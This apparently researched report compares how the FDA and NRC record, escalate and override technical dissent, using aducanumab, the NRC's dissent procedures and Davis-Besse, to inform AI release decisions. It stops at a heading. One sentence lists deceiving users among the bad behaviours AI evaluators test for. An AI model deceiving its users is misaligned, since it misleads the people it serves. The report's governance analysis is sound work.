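# Recorded technical dissent in high-stakes approvals: nuclear and drug precedents for AI

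## How nuclear licences, drug approvals and AI releases are decided, and where dissent enters

On 26 April 2021, senior officials of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) met to discuss aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Sylva Collins, head of the agency's biostatistics office, argued that the evidence was too weak for any kind of approval. The director of the FDA's drug centre and most of the other senior officials at the meeting supported approval. Dunn (2021), then director of the agency's neuroscience office, recorded these positions in a summary memorandum. The FDA approved the drug six weeks after the meeting.

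Collins's objection is an example of technical dissent, which is a reviewer's or adviser's stated disagreement, on technical grounds, with a decision an organisation has proposed or made. The approval was an override, meaning a decision by someone with authority that goes against what reviewers or advisers recommended. An official can also override reviewers by refusing or restricting a product they wanted to approve. The FDA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, both have written procedures for handling such disagreements and a long public record of cases. Companies that build advanced AI models now face the same kind of disagreement, in which some of the people who tested a model think it should not be released and someone above them has to decide.

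An override is not necessarily a mistake, because reviewers can be wrong and often disagree with one another. Two FDA reviewers, Kevin Krudys on the clinical side and the statistician Tristan Massie, studied the same aducanumab trials and reached opposite recommendations, so either approval or rejection would have overridden one of them.

### Who reviews, who advises and who decides

A five-member Commission heads the NRC, which by its own count employs about 3,000 people. According to the NRC in 2008, the US President names one member as chairman, but all five have equal authority in the Commission's decisions. Below them, the executive director for operations, the top staff official, runs the agency's technical offices. One of these offices handles applications for new reactors, licence renewals and power increases at existing plants, according to the NRC's *Organization and Functions,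 Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2025). The office's engineers review an application and draft the agency's position, and managers sign the draft as it moves up.

Much of this doesn't need a vote by the commissioners, because an older NRC directive delegates licensing and enforcement to the executive director. When a question needs a vote, the staff send the commissioners a paper with a recommendation, and the commissioners vote on it. The decision-maker can therefore be a manager, the executive director or the Commission, depending on what is at stake. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of experts, also gives advice but does not issue licences.

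The FDA divides its reviews by discipline. For aducanumab, clinical reviewers, statisticians, clinical pharmacologists and safety reviewers each examined the application and wrote their own conclusions. The clinical reviewers worked in a neurology division under Dunn, while the statisticians worked in Collins's office, in a separate branch of the drug centre. A neurology manager who wants to approve a drug is therefore not the statisticians' boss. The two groups' first shared superior was the centre's director, Patrizia Cavazzoni. Dunn signed the approval letter to Biogen, but Cavazzoni had backed the approval at the April meeting and also wrote a memo of her own. The person who signs an FDA decision may therefore not be the most senior person who shaped it.

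The FDA can also convene an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that votes on questions from the agency. The agency generally follows these votes but does not have to (House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, 2022; Aduhelm is aducanumab's trade name).

An AI company usually both reviews its own models and decides whether to release them. Evaluators test a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or computer intrusion, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving its users. Safety leads combine the results, judge whether the safeguards are good enough and make a recommendation. An executive, often the chief executive, then decides. Most of the large developers have published a safety framework, which sets out the company's own rules for testing and release. Outside testers sometimes get access to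 a model before release, but usually by arrangement with the company. Job titles and the amount written down vary considerably between developers.

### Three kinds of dissent

NRC employees who had a role in creating or reviewing a document can object to it while it is still a draft, through a procedure called non-concurrence, according to the agency's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*. The NRC's 2008 page *Open Work Environment* explains that the employee writes down the objection, which can accompany the draft through each layer of management. The people who sign the document can then read the objection before they commit themselves, while changing course is still easy.

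Objecting to a position the NRC has already adopted is harder and goes through a different procedure, the differing professional opinion (DPO). By then, managers have approved the position and a plant may be operating under it, so anyone who files a DPO is asking managers to reopen a matter they regard as finished.

Staff rarely use either procedure. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) that the agency makes thousands of decisions a year and receives about ten or fewer formal dissents. He said this is because most decisions give no cause for formal dissent and the agency encourages staff to settle differences informally first. The count could also be low because people doubt a formal objection is worth the trouble, so the absence of a filed dissent is weak evidence that everyone agreed.

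Outside experts can record dissent through votes on FDA advisory committees. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee on nervous-system drugs whether it was reasonable to treat Biogen's one positive trial as the primary evidence that aducanumab works. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

A panel's vote and a staff dissent are different kinds of evidence, so they can't simply be added together to measure the weight of opinion against a product. A staff reviewer has usually spent months with the data and can rerun the analysis. Massie reran it for aducanumab and found signs that the drug's apparent effect might have come from placebo patients getting worse faster in the later part of the trial. Panel members work from briefing papers and presentations, and the aducanumab panel met for a single day.

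A panel also answers only what the agency asks. The FDA eventually gave aducanumab accelerated approval, which relies on an effect thought reasonably likely to predict a benefit, in this case the removal of plaque from the brain. Nobody had asked the panel about that route, so its lopsided vote did not directly address the FDA's decision. The vote still had some bearing, because Dunn recorded that members mostly agreed the drug affected plaque but doubted that this had much to do with how patients fared. Collins's dissent addressed the decision more directly, because she specifically opposed accelerated approval as well as every other kind.

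Panel members don't work for the agency, come from several fields, and vote on the record, so a near-unanimous vote is less likely than one reviewer's objection to reflect one person's habits of mind. But the ten "no" votes and one statistician's dissent are not eleven independent findings, because the members had read the FDA's statistical review beforehand and found it convincing, according to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*. The panel's vote is still harder to dismiss because the main briefing document its members read favoured approval. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees reported that the FDA's own internal review found the document more favourable than the split among the staff warranted.

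Within the FDA, every office that reviewed the application except the statisticians' favoured approval, BioPharma Dive reported from the released memos. Almost all the outside experts agreed with the statisticians. Neither count settles who was right, and a decision-maker who cites only one leaves out the other group's advice.

### Documenting, escalating and overriding

Documenting, escalating and overriding a dissent are separate jobs, and an organisation that does one well may still do the others badly. Documenting means recording the objection and its reasons where others can find them later. Escalating means getting the objection to someone with the authority to act on it while there is still time. Overriding means deciding against it, ideally with written reasons that answer the dissenter's arguments.

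A recent NRC case shows how dissent is documented and escalated on a small matter. In a paper asking the Commission to revise the reactor inspection programme, NRC staff disclosed that a colleague had filed a non-concurrence about the test for deciding whether an inspector's finding counts as more than minor. The commissioners therefore had the objection before them, at least in outline. Herrera's *Staff Requirements* (2026) then relayed the Commission's approval of what appears to be the same package, including the new test. Although the objection failed, this was not an override in the sense used here, because the commissioners did what the staff as a whole recommended.

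The dissent over aducanumab was recorded more fully and moved up the agency more slowly. Dunn's memorandum lists Massie's objections one by one, and minutes in the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *Aduhelm Investigation Food and Drug Administration Selected Investigation Documents* (2022) show the offices arguing over method. The statisticians compared individual patients and found little or no link between losing plaque and declining more slowly. The pharmacologists compared whole treatment groups, found a strong link, and replied that patient-level comparisons can mislead. The record is detailed enough for a later reader to follow that dispute and form a view. Collins's own dissent at the decisive meeting, however, takes up one sentence of a 68-page memorandum.

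A statistical reviewer told colleagues in September 2019 that the evidence fell short of the legal standard. In October 2020 the head of the neuroscience office concluded that the dispute could not be resolved without postponing the outside panel's meeting, and the meeting went ahead. The centre's director was not briefed until after the panel had met, nineteen months after the reviewer raised the objection. The FDA's internal review later found that the agency had not dealt with the disagreement early enough. The dissent was in writing and everyone involved knew about it, but it was escalated too late.

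The senior officials gave reasons for the override. Cavazzoni acknowledged the statisticians' recommendation in writing and stated that she disagreed with it, as MM+M's *Memos reveal extent of FDA's internal discord over Aduhelm* recounted. Peter Stein, who ran the FDA's office for new drugs, went further and responded directly to Massie's argument about the placebo group. Stein objected that Massie had compared subsets of patients instead of whole treatment groups, and said the drug's measured advantage over placebo was similar before and after a mid-trial change in dosing, Fierce Biotech reported. Even if Stein was wrong, his reply is useful because it gives critics something definite to check, which a bare statement that the director had "considered all views" would not.

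### Judging other people's products, and judging one's own

The NRC and the FDA rule on other organisations' reactors and drugs. Both agencies come under pressure, and much of the recent pressure on the NRC has been to move faster. But the people deciding whether to approve aducanumab stood to receive none of the revenue, which Biogen's planners estimated might reach $18 billion a year. An AI executive who overrides the company's evaluators is ruling on the company's own product. The company collects the revenue if it releases the model and loses ground to competitors if it doesn't. The executive may well decide honestly and correctly, but outsiders have less reason to assume so, and the evaluators whose advice the executive rejects work for the same company.

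In the aducanumab case, Biogen is therefore the closest counterpart to an AI company. House investigators found that leaders of its Alzheimer's programme had their own doubts about a label covering every stage of the disease, because the trials had enrolled only patients at an early stage. The FDA had suggested the broad label, and Biogen apparently never told the agency about these doubts. One internal document recorded that there was "NO plan to push back". The doubts became public because Congress investigated for eighteen months and reviewed more than 500,000 pages from the company and the agency.

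This is roughly what one would expect to happen to dissent inside a firm with a lot of money at stake, and it happened in an industry with a strong regulator. When a company releases an AI model on its own authority, there may be no outside reviewers to catch concerns that its internal reviewers withheld.

The separation between regulator and company is never perfect, though, and a formally independent regulator can still drift towards the applicant's side. FDA and Biogen staff had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the year before the company finished its application, and they later wrote the panel's briefing document together. FDA staff drafted one paragraph that the agency then asked Biogen to move into the company's section. The FDA's internal review defended the early collaboration, given the need for Alzheimer's treatments, but concluded that the joint document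 was inappropriate when the agency's own reviewers disagreed.

Public agencies leave more ways than AI companies do for dissent to get beyond the managers who overrode it. Under the NRC's directive on the DPO procedure, employees can take a safety concern to the agency's inspector general or to Congress whether or not they file a DPO. Legislators can also request the records. In a September 2026 letter to the NRC's chairman, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) requested documents including non-concurrences, as part of an inquiry into the agency's sweeping revision of its rules. An AI company's internal objections start out as private business records, and the executives who overrode them also control who can read them unless a law, a court or the company's own rules require otherwise.

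## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's dissent procedures

The NRC sets out its rules on dissent in three management directives, which its staff must follow. Directive 10.160 covers the open door policy, 10.158 covers non-concurrence and 10.159 covers differing professional opinions (DPOs). In late November 2025, the current versions dated from 2015, 2020 and 2023, according to the NRC's *Volume 10*, an index of its personnel directives. In March 2026 the agency revised the two formal procedures, non-concurrence and the DPO, to make them much faster. Mike King, the executive director for operations, spoke mostly about speed when he described the revision, so the 2020 and 2023 directives are still the more detailed guide to how the steps fit together.

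### Informal discussion and the open door

An NRC engineer who disagrees with a colleague's analysis should first discuss it with a supervisor and then, if necessary, with the managers responsible for the disputed position. Directive 10.159 (NRC, 2023) sets no time limit for these conversations and doesn't require anyone to track or record them. Staff must try them before using a formal procedure, unless their circumstances prevent it.

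Most disagreements probably end in informal discussion, but nobody knows how many. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, reported broad agreement among his interviewees that the number can't be measured. John Harrison worked in the NRC's Office of Enforcement, which runs both formal procedures, and led the agency's own review of them. Informal discussion is quick and fairly painless because nobody takes notes. But without notes, if an engineer drops an objection, a later investigator can't tell whether a good argument changed the engineer's mind or the engineer just gave up.

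The open door policy lets any employee take any work-related concern to any supervisor or manager in the agency, including those above their own boss. It is broader than the formal procedures and is open to staff who can't file a non-concurrence on a document because they had no part in it. Employees don't have to use it before filing a formal dissent.

Employees who don't want to sign a document or file an objection to it can ask to have their names removed. The final version then doesn't show that they were reviewers. Their supervisor must tell the remaining signers about the disagreement, but it gets no tracking number or formal evaluation. A manager may not remove an employee's name to stop that person from filing a non-concurrence.

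### Non-concurrence on a draft

Before the NRC issues a document, the people who wrote and reviewed it sign to show that they agree with it, a step the agency calls concurrence. Under directive 10.158, revised in November 2020 (NRC, 2020), an employee can file a non-concurrence once signing has begun. The document's author, contributors, assigned reviewers and listed signatories can all file one. Other employees need a manager's agreement, and contractors can't use the procedure.

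An employee who objects writes down the reasons, the possible effect on the agency's mission and what the agency should do instead. The employee's supervisor adds comments and may join the objection. A coordinator then drafts a short summary of the issues for the employee to check and mark up. The coordinator also writes an evaluation of what the agency will change and why, which must be detailed enough for an independent reader to understand the outcome. An employee who only wants the objection on file can decline the written evaluation, and managers then do not have to write one.

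The manager who approves the response to an objection normally ranks one level above the person who will sign the document. The NRC introduced this rule in the 2020 revision, and it stops signers from judging objections to their own documents. However, the approver belongs to the same chain of command and may be just as keen to see the document issued.

The completed form then goes to everyone on the list of signatories, including those who have already agreed, and they can withdraw their agreement after reading it. This gives a specialist who missed the problem a second chance to object. A private complaint to a senior manager lacks this advantage because the other reviewers might never hear about it.

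The signer normally waits until the approver has dealt with the objection. In the rare cases when the document can't wait, the signer must first consult the director of the Office of Enforcement. A non-concurrence therefore usually works as a stay, a pause in the decision while someone considers the dissent. The NRC directive also forbids managers to hold the employee who objected accountable for the delay. The employee may need that protection because people waiting for a licence or a report will often know whose objection is holding it up.

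If the document is going to the Commission, the form recording the dissent must be enclosed. The official who signs the paper chooses whether to mention the dissent in the text, as the NRC staff did in the paper on the reactor inspection programme. An enclosure alone is weaker, because a busy commissioner might read the paper and skip the attachments. The Commission's own procedures partly address this by calling for staff papers to include any significant differing opinions.

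Sometimes the employee comes to agree, often because the draft has changed. The final document then contains no record of the objection, but the agency keeps the form. An employee who still disagrees must do any work the decision assigns, but can file a differing professional opinion (DPO) on the same point after the document is issued.

### The differing professional opinion

A DPO requires more of the employee, because it challenges a position the agency has already adopted. On the form, the employee must identify the disputed position and the document that contains it, then explain the opposing view and its significance for safety or security. The employee must also assess what will happen if the agency rejects the dissent, and propose alternatives. Finally, the employee rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low.

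These questions require the dissenter to explain the consequences of an error as well as identify it. A mistake in a calculation might mean that a safety system could fail in an earthquake, or only that a report needs correcting, and a manager from another specialty may not be able to tell which.

The official who manages the dissent programme screens each differing professional opinion (DPO) with the director of the Office of Enforcement. They reject objections to draft positions, matters the Commission is already reviewing, and complaints about pay, discipline or misconduct, which have their own procedures. They can also reject an issue already considered as a DPO, unless the employee brings significant new information. During screening, the programme manager may bring the employee and the decision-maker together to seek a quick settlement. If they reach one, the employee withdraws the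 DPO. The NRC keeps the file of a withdrawn case but doesn't post it on the internal website where staff can look up closed cases, so colleagues learn less from a dissent settled early than from one that goes through the full process.

The NRC does not accept fully anonymous DPOs, but it may refer them to its investigators or to the adviser who handles outside allegations. An employee who wants confidentiality can give an unsigned DPO to a manager or to the programme manager, who files it as a surrogate and relays messages. The directive warns that this may not protect the employee's identity. It may fail quite often, because only a few people may know enough to write a detailed objection to a particular analysis.

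If a differing professional opinion (DPO) passes screening, the agency appoints a panel, normally of three people. One member comes from a list of names that the dissenter can supply. The chair is a senior manager or senior technical adviser, usually from a different office, and can never be the dissenter's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. The agency also excludes, as far as possible, anyone who helped form the disputed position.

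The panel first meets the dissenter and writes a summary of the issues for both to agree on. This helps keep the panel from replacing the dissenter's question with an easier one. The summary also limits the dissenter, because new issues normally need a separate differing professional opinion (DPO) or a conversation with a supervisor, and any appeal must stay within the same scope. If the dissenter doesn't reply within ten business days, the panel can proceed using the original form.

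The panel then interviews people and reviews the records. It can ask for help from other offices, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, or outside experts such as those at the national laboratories. The panel should not consider the dissenter's qualifications or possible motives. This is a good rule because a person with a grudge may still have found a real fault in a safety analysis.

The panel's report is advisory. The decision normally belongs to the head of the office or region that produced the disputed document, or to a deputy. So even if the panel is fairly independent, the decision-maker is not, because accepting the dissent may mean admitting that their own office was wrong. The decision-maker must give the dissenter a memo that explains the decision clearly enough for an independent reader to follow. If the panel supported the dissenter and the decision-maker rejects its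 advice, the reader can compare the memo with the panel's report.

A dissenter who loses has 15 business days to appeal to the executive director for operations, or to the Commission if the office that made the decision reports directly to the commissioners. The appeal should focus on technical flaws in that decision. The original decision-maker responds in writing, and whoever hears the appeal can consult anyone but doesn't have to appoint a new panel. The programme allows no further appeal. Contractors can file a differing professional opinion (DPO) but can't appeal, so the office they challenge normally makes the final decision.

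The directive does not automatically suspend the disputed position while a DPO is under review. If a DPO appears to identify an immediate danger to the public, the programme manager alerts senior managers and the Commission, who can act at once. Otherwise the position stands, and a plant may keep running under it, as California's Diablo Canyon did during a DPO about earthquake risk.

The 2023 directive set a goal for each stage, in business days:

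| Stage | Goal |
|---|---|
| Screening | 10 |
| Attempt at a quick settlement | 10 |
| Appointing the panel | 10 |
| Panel's report | 75 |
| Decision | 30 |
| **Whole DPO** | **135** |
| **Appeal, from filing to decision** | **77** |

A dissenter who took the full 15 days to appeal would wait 227 business days, or about 45 weeks, for a final answer, even if everyone met these goals. The director of the Office of Enforcement could also extend the 135-day goal.

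### Who gets to read the dissent

When a differing professional opinion (DPO) case closes, the agency compiles a file of the original form, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal papers, and keeps it for 30 years. Staff can see the outcomes of closed cases on the internal website, although the agency restricts access to some of the files.

Publication is less certain. The programme manager asks whether the dissenter wants management to consider releasing the file, and a dissenter who says yes can ask to have their name removed. Management then decides whether to publish, whatever the dissenter prefers. Under the NRC directive, the official who decided the DPO makes the final choice of which parts to release, with advice from the agency's lawyers. An official who rejects a dissent therefore has a large say in whether outsiders can check the reasons. Federal freedom-of-information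 law limits that power, because anyone can request the file and the agency must then consider releasing it.

When the NRC asks for public comment on a document that is the subject of a published differing professional opinion (DPO), the agency must mention the DPO in the official notice and tell readers where to find the file. People outside the agency then learn of the dissent while they can still comment on the document.

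While a case is open, the DPO form and the panel's report go only to people who need them. Dissenters can still discuss their objections in detail at meetings of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, including public ones, if they coordinate with their managers first. They and their managers must make clear that the agency hasn't yet decided on the dissent.

### What earlier reviews found and changed

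The NRC's inspector general audited the DPO programme in 2000, and a special panel reviewed it in 2002 and published its findings as NUREG-1763. In May 2004 the agency revised the DPO directive, first approved by the NRC (1999), to take account of both reviews. The 2000 audit covered differing professional "views" as well as "opinions", but the title of the 2004 directive mentions only opinions, which suggests that the agency had merged two procedures.

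For Harrison's broader 2018 project, he and his colleagues collected more than 400 concerns about non-concurrences and DPOs from surveys, written comments and interviews. They interviewed the agency's senior managers, people who had filed dissents and people who had reviewed them. They also interviewed people from the industry's trade association, two power companies and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC.

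The concerns fell into 24 categories, including reviewers' independence and objectivity, the quality of their work and the time cases took. Harrison compared the complaints with the agency's tracking data, which confirmed that both procedures were slow. The tracking systems held no information on the other complaints, so the NRC had only testimony about bias or poor reviews. That may help to explain why later reforms concentrated on delay, which is much easier to measure than a panel's fairness.

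Harrison also compared the NRC with other organisations and recommended that it appoint an ombudsman, as NASA, the FDA's drug centre and Pfizer had done. The 2023 directive does not list an ombudsman. It assigns much of an ombudsman's work to the programme manager, who promotes the programme, screens submissions, tries to settle them and may file one as a surrogate. A single experienced person can probably move cases quickly, but an employee who distrusts that person has fewer people to go to inside the programme.

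### How often staff dissent, and what happens to them

The NRC has long received few formal dissents. In slides for its staff, it charted yearly non-concurrences from 2007 to 2019 on a scale that stops at 25, and DPOs on one that stops at 10. No year exceeded those limits, and most may have been well below them. King's more recent figure of about ten or fewer a year covers both procedures together.

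It is hard to say what number of filings would be good. The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. They also thought the agency should keep the procedures even if no dissent ever changed a decision, because the procedures would still let staff put their views on file and get an answer.

The share of dissents that succeed, in whole or in part, would be more informative, but neither the slides nor King's figure gives it. People outside the agency can't work it out without such data. The NRC could estimate it from its own files, because the cover sheet of each non-concurrence shows whether the employee came to agree, accepted some changes but still objected, kept objecting outright or dropped the matter. The estimate would be imprecise, because an employee who "concurred" may have won a change to the document or may only have found the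 explanation convincing.

The risk to the dissenter is another gap. The NRC defines reprisal as harassment, intimidation, retaliation or discrimination by managers or colleagues. It also recognises a "chilling effect", in which people reasonably believe that management is suppressing, discouraging or punishing dissent. In June 2018 the agency completed a study of both problems, which it later cited as one reason for revising the non-concurrence and DPO directives. The 2023 NRC directive omits the study's figures, so the citation shows that the agency took the problem seriously but not how common reprisal was.

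The written rules against retaliation are fairly strong. Managers must not count a differing professional opinion against an employee in a performance appraisal, and anyone who retaliates may face discipline. An employee who suspects reprisal can go to the inspector general, go to a separate federal office that protects whistleblowers, or file a grievance. Under the directive, the Office of Enforcement also asks the inspector general how many reprisal allegations were made and how many of them investigators substantiated.

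Such counts will miss a good deal. An employee who expects trouble may never file a dissent, and so have no reprisal to report. Managers can also take personnel action against a dissenter for unrelated reasons, since filing a DPO shouldn't protect someone who does poor work, but this leaves room for argument about the real reason for a bad appraisal or a missed promotion. Harrison argued that a bad experience can discourage the dissenter's colleagues as well as the dissenter.

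### The 2026 revision

The NRC had legal and practical reasons for the changes it announced in March 2026. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the agency to update its dissent process so that its effect on decisions and schedules is "commensurate with the safety significance of the differing opinion". President Trump called for a broader overhaul of the agency in Executive Order 14300, issued in 2025. As the NRC quotes it, the order also directs the agency to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety when licensing reactors.

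King gave a more everyday reason, telling Nuclear News that the agency had been slow to resolve dissents and that many were "not all that safety significant". Staff now use a screening tool to rank each dissent by its importance for safety, and the more important ones get more resources. They also check whether the agency has dealt with the issue before, which the 2023 directive already allowed for DPOs. People assigned to a case now work on it full time instead of fitting it in around their normal jobs.

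The NRC now aims to finish a non-concurrence in 11 to 15 business days, compared with the 59 that such cases had historically taken. For DPOs, it replaced a goal of 135 business days with one of 11 to 21. Because the agency sometimes missed the 135-day goal, the actual time saved on DPOs may be even larger than the difference between the two goals.

The new targets also set a timeline for handling the non-concurrence itself. The 2020 directive set no fixed time limit. The schedule depended on the document's due date, which managers could move to give an objection enough time.

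Under the 2023 goals, screening a DPO, attempting a settlement and appointing a panel could take 30 business days, and the panel then had another 75 to report. To finish everything in 21 days, the NRC must run steps at the same time, drop some of them or do each one much faster. King said the changes would not affect how thorough the reviews are. He may be right about simple cases, especially if much of the old delay was time cases spent waiting for someone to work on them. But a complicated dispute about how a reactor behaves in an accident might need new calculations, and full-time staff can speed those up only somewhat.

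By then the agency had tried the new process on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days, 87% less than the historical figure. The trials show that the NRC can deal with at least some objections to drafts very quickly. They provide little evidence about DPOs, in which a panel has to re-examine a settled position and an office head may have to reverse it. The two non-concurrences may also have been quick because they were easy. Nuclear News didn't report what the objections were about, how they ended or whether the employees thought the answers were adequate.

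### Is faster better?

Much of the case for speed is convincing, and it predates the executive order. In 2018, Harrison's interviewees largely agreed that the effort spent on a dissent should match its importance. They also wanted the agency to keep the procedures as open as before and to save time only after someone had filed. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), which drew on a private workshop of former commissioners, senior managers and staff, similarly recommended quicker handling of DPOs, early exits and more effort for the issues that matter most to safety. The alliance promotes advanced reactors and its members want faster licensing, so its support is weaker evidence than support from people who had filed dissents themselves.

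Dissenters would also benefit from faster reviews. A differing professional opinion (DPO) doesn't suspend the disputed position, so if the dissenter is right, the agency keeps relying on a mistake throughout the review. An answer in four weeks would be much better than one in ten months, as long as the quality is the same.

The main argument against the 21-day timeline is that the quality of reviews could suffer. In its 2023 directive, the NRC warned against "a schedule-driven process" that fails to recognise an issue's significance and complexity, and said some differing professional opinions (DPOs) might need more than 135 business days. The agency has not explained what has changed since then to make 21 days enough for the hardest cases.

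The screening tool has a more basic problem. Many technical dissenters think the agency has underestimated the significance of a danger. If the tool relies on the same assumptions as the disputed position, it will give a low rating to dissents that challenge those assumptions, and they will get the shortest review. The non-concurrence over the inspection programme was close to such a case, since it challenged a test of significance. Under the 2023 directive, the form includes the dissenter's own ratings, but King did not say how much weight they carry against the tool's. Ranking dissents early is still reasonable, since the agency can't fully investigate every objection. It would be safer if someone independent of the disputed position did the ranking and the dissenter could contest it.

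The NRC is speeding up its dissent procedures while it rewrites many of the rules that staff might object to, which adds to the concern. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray counted 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents in that overhaul. They said they supported efficient regulation but questioned whether the agency had assessed the combined effect of the changes on safety and independent oversight. The letter does not criticise the new deadlines, but the dissents it requests, together with management's responses, would show whether quick answers had addressed the objections or only closed the cases.

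## Davis-Besse, Diablo Canyon and NuScale: three nuclear decisions

Many of the internal papers from older disputes are now public, which makes it easier to judge whether the NRC answered a dissent or merely closed the case. The dispute at Davis-Besse in Ohio was about cracked metal, the one at Diablo Canyon in California was about earthquakes, and the one over NuScale's small reactor design was about boron in the cooling water.

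### Davis-Besse: the order the NRC drafted and never issued

A reactor like Davis-Besse has a thick steel lid, called the vessel head, bolted over the core. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid and guide the control rods, which can shut the reactor down. The water underneath is hot, under great pressure and slightly acidic from the boric acid that helps control the reaction. In early 2001, operators of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of their nozzles. A crack along a nozzle's length usually just leaks, but one that goes all the way around could let the pressure blow the nozzle out of the lid, and cooling water would escape through the hole. If the backup systems also failed, the core could melt.

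In August 2001 the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant refuelled at the end of March. The NRC's inspector general reconstructed what happened next in a December 2002 report, which Arora (2013) reproduced in *Davis-Besse*. By mid-November the agency had resolved the issue with the other 11 plants in the highest-risk groups.

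The staff had a strong case for an early inspection. All six of the other US reactors from the same manufacturer had cracks, three of them the dangerous kind. FirstEnergy's photographs from earlier inspections were too poor to show that its own nozzles were sound. On 16 November Samuel Collins, who ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, sent up a draft order to close the plant by the end of the year. He wrote that without the inspections "adequate protection of the public health and safety cannot be assured". The agency's lawyers had no legal objection, and the executive director for operations, William Travers, forwarded the draft to the commissioners.

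About a week later, Collins had a senior manager phone FirstEnergy's president, tell him about the order and ask what might persuade the NRC not to issue it. The company quickly offered to shut down on 16 February, six weeks earlier than planned, and to run the reactor slightly cooler until then. It would also put off maintenance on safety equipment and assign a worker to switch over the emergency water supply after an accident.

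On 28 November, between 12 and 16 NRC staff debated the offer for several hours, and the manager in charge called two votes. The first was on whether to accept the offer, and three people voted to go ahead with the order instead. The second was on whether the plant would lose a nozzle or have some other serious accident before 16 February. Everyone agreed that losing a nozzle was unlikely. Collins accepted the offer, and the NRC never issued the order. The staff could not give the inspector general a record of the discussion or a list of who had attended.

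### Whether anyone formally dissented

None of the three filed a formal dissent. When Collins met them the next day, they told him they didn't feel strongly enough to file a differing professional view or a DPO, the two procedures then available. As a result, no panel reviewed their objections and they received no written answer. In *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*, Travers told the commissioners that it was "the staff's judgment" that the plant could run until February, but didn't mention that three people had voted the other way.

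One of the three, Steven Long, did put his objection in writing, but only in February 2003. Long was a senior risk analyst who had spent 16 years bringing risk calculations into the agency's work. In a memo to the commissioners, *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (Long, 2003), he wrote that managers had outnumbered technical reviewers at the meeting. He recalled that on the first vote the managers opposed the order and the reviewers favoured it. He had thought the vote was a quick "show of hands" before someone weighed the arguments.

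Long's account conflicts with his managers'. Brian Sheron of the reactor regulation office told a radio reporter that management "did not override any staff" and that the staff were unanimous about safety (Schaefer 2002, in *Regulating the NRC*). The agency later presented the second vote as meaning that there was no significant safety concern. Long accepted that a nozzle was unlikely to come off before 16 February, but denied that this ruled out a significant safety concern. His objection is sound, because even an unlikely accident can be too likely to accept when the damage would be so great.

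Long wrote after the plant's condition had become a scandal, so hindsight may have affected his memory. But he sent copies to Collins and Sheron, who could have contradicted him. If he described the first vote correctly, the managers overrode the technical reviewers, even though the second vote was unanimous.

### The argument about risk

The NRC estimated the added risk of core damage by multiplying the chance of a cracked nozzle causing a loss of cooling water, 1 in 50 per year, by the chance of such an accident damaging the core, about 1 in 370. The result was about 1 in 18,500 per year, which roughly doubled the plant's existing risk. Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), examined the calculation in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). The NRC had borrowed its guidance on changes to plant licences, under which it would generally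 refuse any increase of more than 1 in 100,000 per year. The estimated increase was more than five times that limit.

NRC officials replied that the extra risk would last only seven weeks and that they had allowed much higher levels at other plants. They put the added chance of core damage over that period at about 1 in 200,000. That was still ten times the figure in other NRC guidance, on temporarily relaxing a plant's operating rules.

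Long's main complaint was that the numbers were too unreliable to use. US engineers had discovered this kind of cracking only that year, and the agency needed inspections to build a decent model of it, but managers were using a poor model to argue for delaying an inspection. He also objected to the standard the calculation implied. By his arithmetic, 2 of the country's 69 reactors of this type could lose a nozzle every year and still meet that standard, although the NRC's regulations require an "extremely low probability" of such a rupture.

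Staff had chosen the 31 December deadline to give plants time to book scarce inspection crews. They had no technical reason for that exact day, and had no good answer when the commissioners' aides asked why running on 5 January would be worse than running on 31 December. Long thought this was a reason for more caution. He argued that the same risk analysis, applied to the five months before the deadline, wouldn't have justified waiting even that long, so it couldn't justify another 47 days.

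### What the inspection found

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002 as agreed. Inspectors found cracked nozzles, but the damage was within the range the NRC staff had predicted, and the one crack running around a nozzle did not go through the wall. In early March, workers found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid, where leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which had begun to bulge, held back the reactor's water. GAO called it the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

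Neither side had predicted the hole. One NRC engineer told the inspector general that corrosion of the lid "was not on the radar screen". Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, argued that critics were judging the decision by something the staff couldn't have known. He called this "Monday-morning quarterbacking" in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003) and pointed out that the staff had been right about the cracks.

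His defence answers the charge that the staff ignored a known hole, but not Long's argument that the models left out too much to replace an inspection. The hole was a dramatic example of what they left out. FirstEnergy's risk assessment even excluded the nozzles at the centre of the lid, where the corrosion and the circumferential crack were found. GAO's consultants went further and argued that the NRC should have expected corrosion, because French plants had already dealt with it and laboratories had published tests.

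The delay did not cause an accident, and an inspection in December would mainly have ended the danger sooner. How much that would have mattered depends partly on how fast the hole grew. GAO thought the corrosion had probably taken several years. A later analysis, which the NRC learned of in 2007, concluded that the hole could have formed in a few weeks. If so, much of the damage may have happened during the extra time the NRC allowed. But FirstEnergy had commissioned that analysis for a dispute with its insurer, so it had a financial interest in the result.

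### Reasons written a year late

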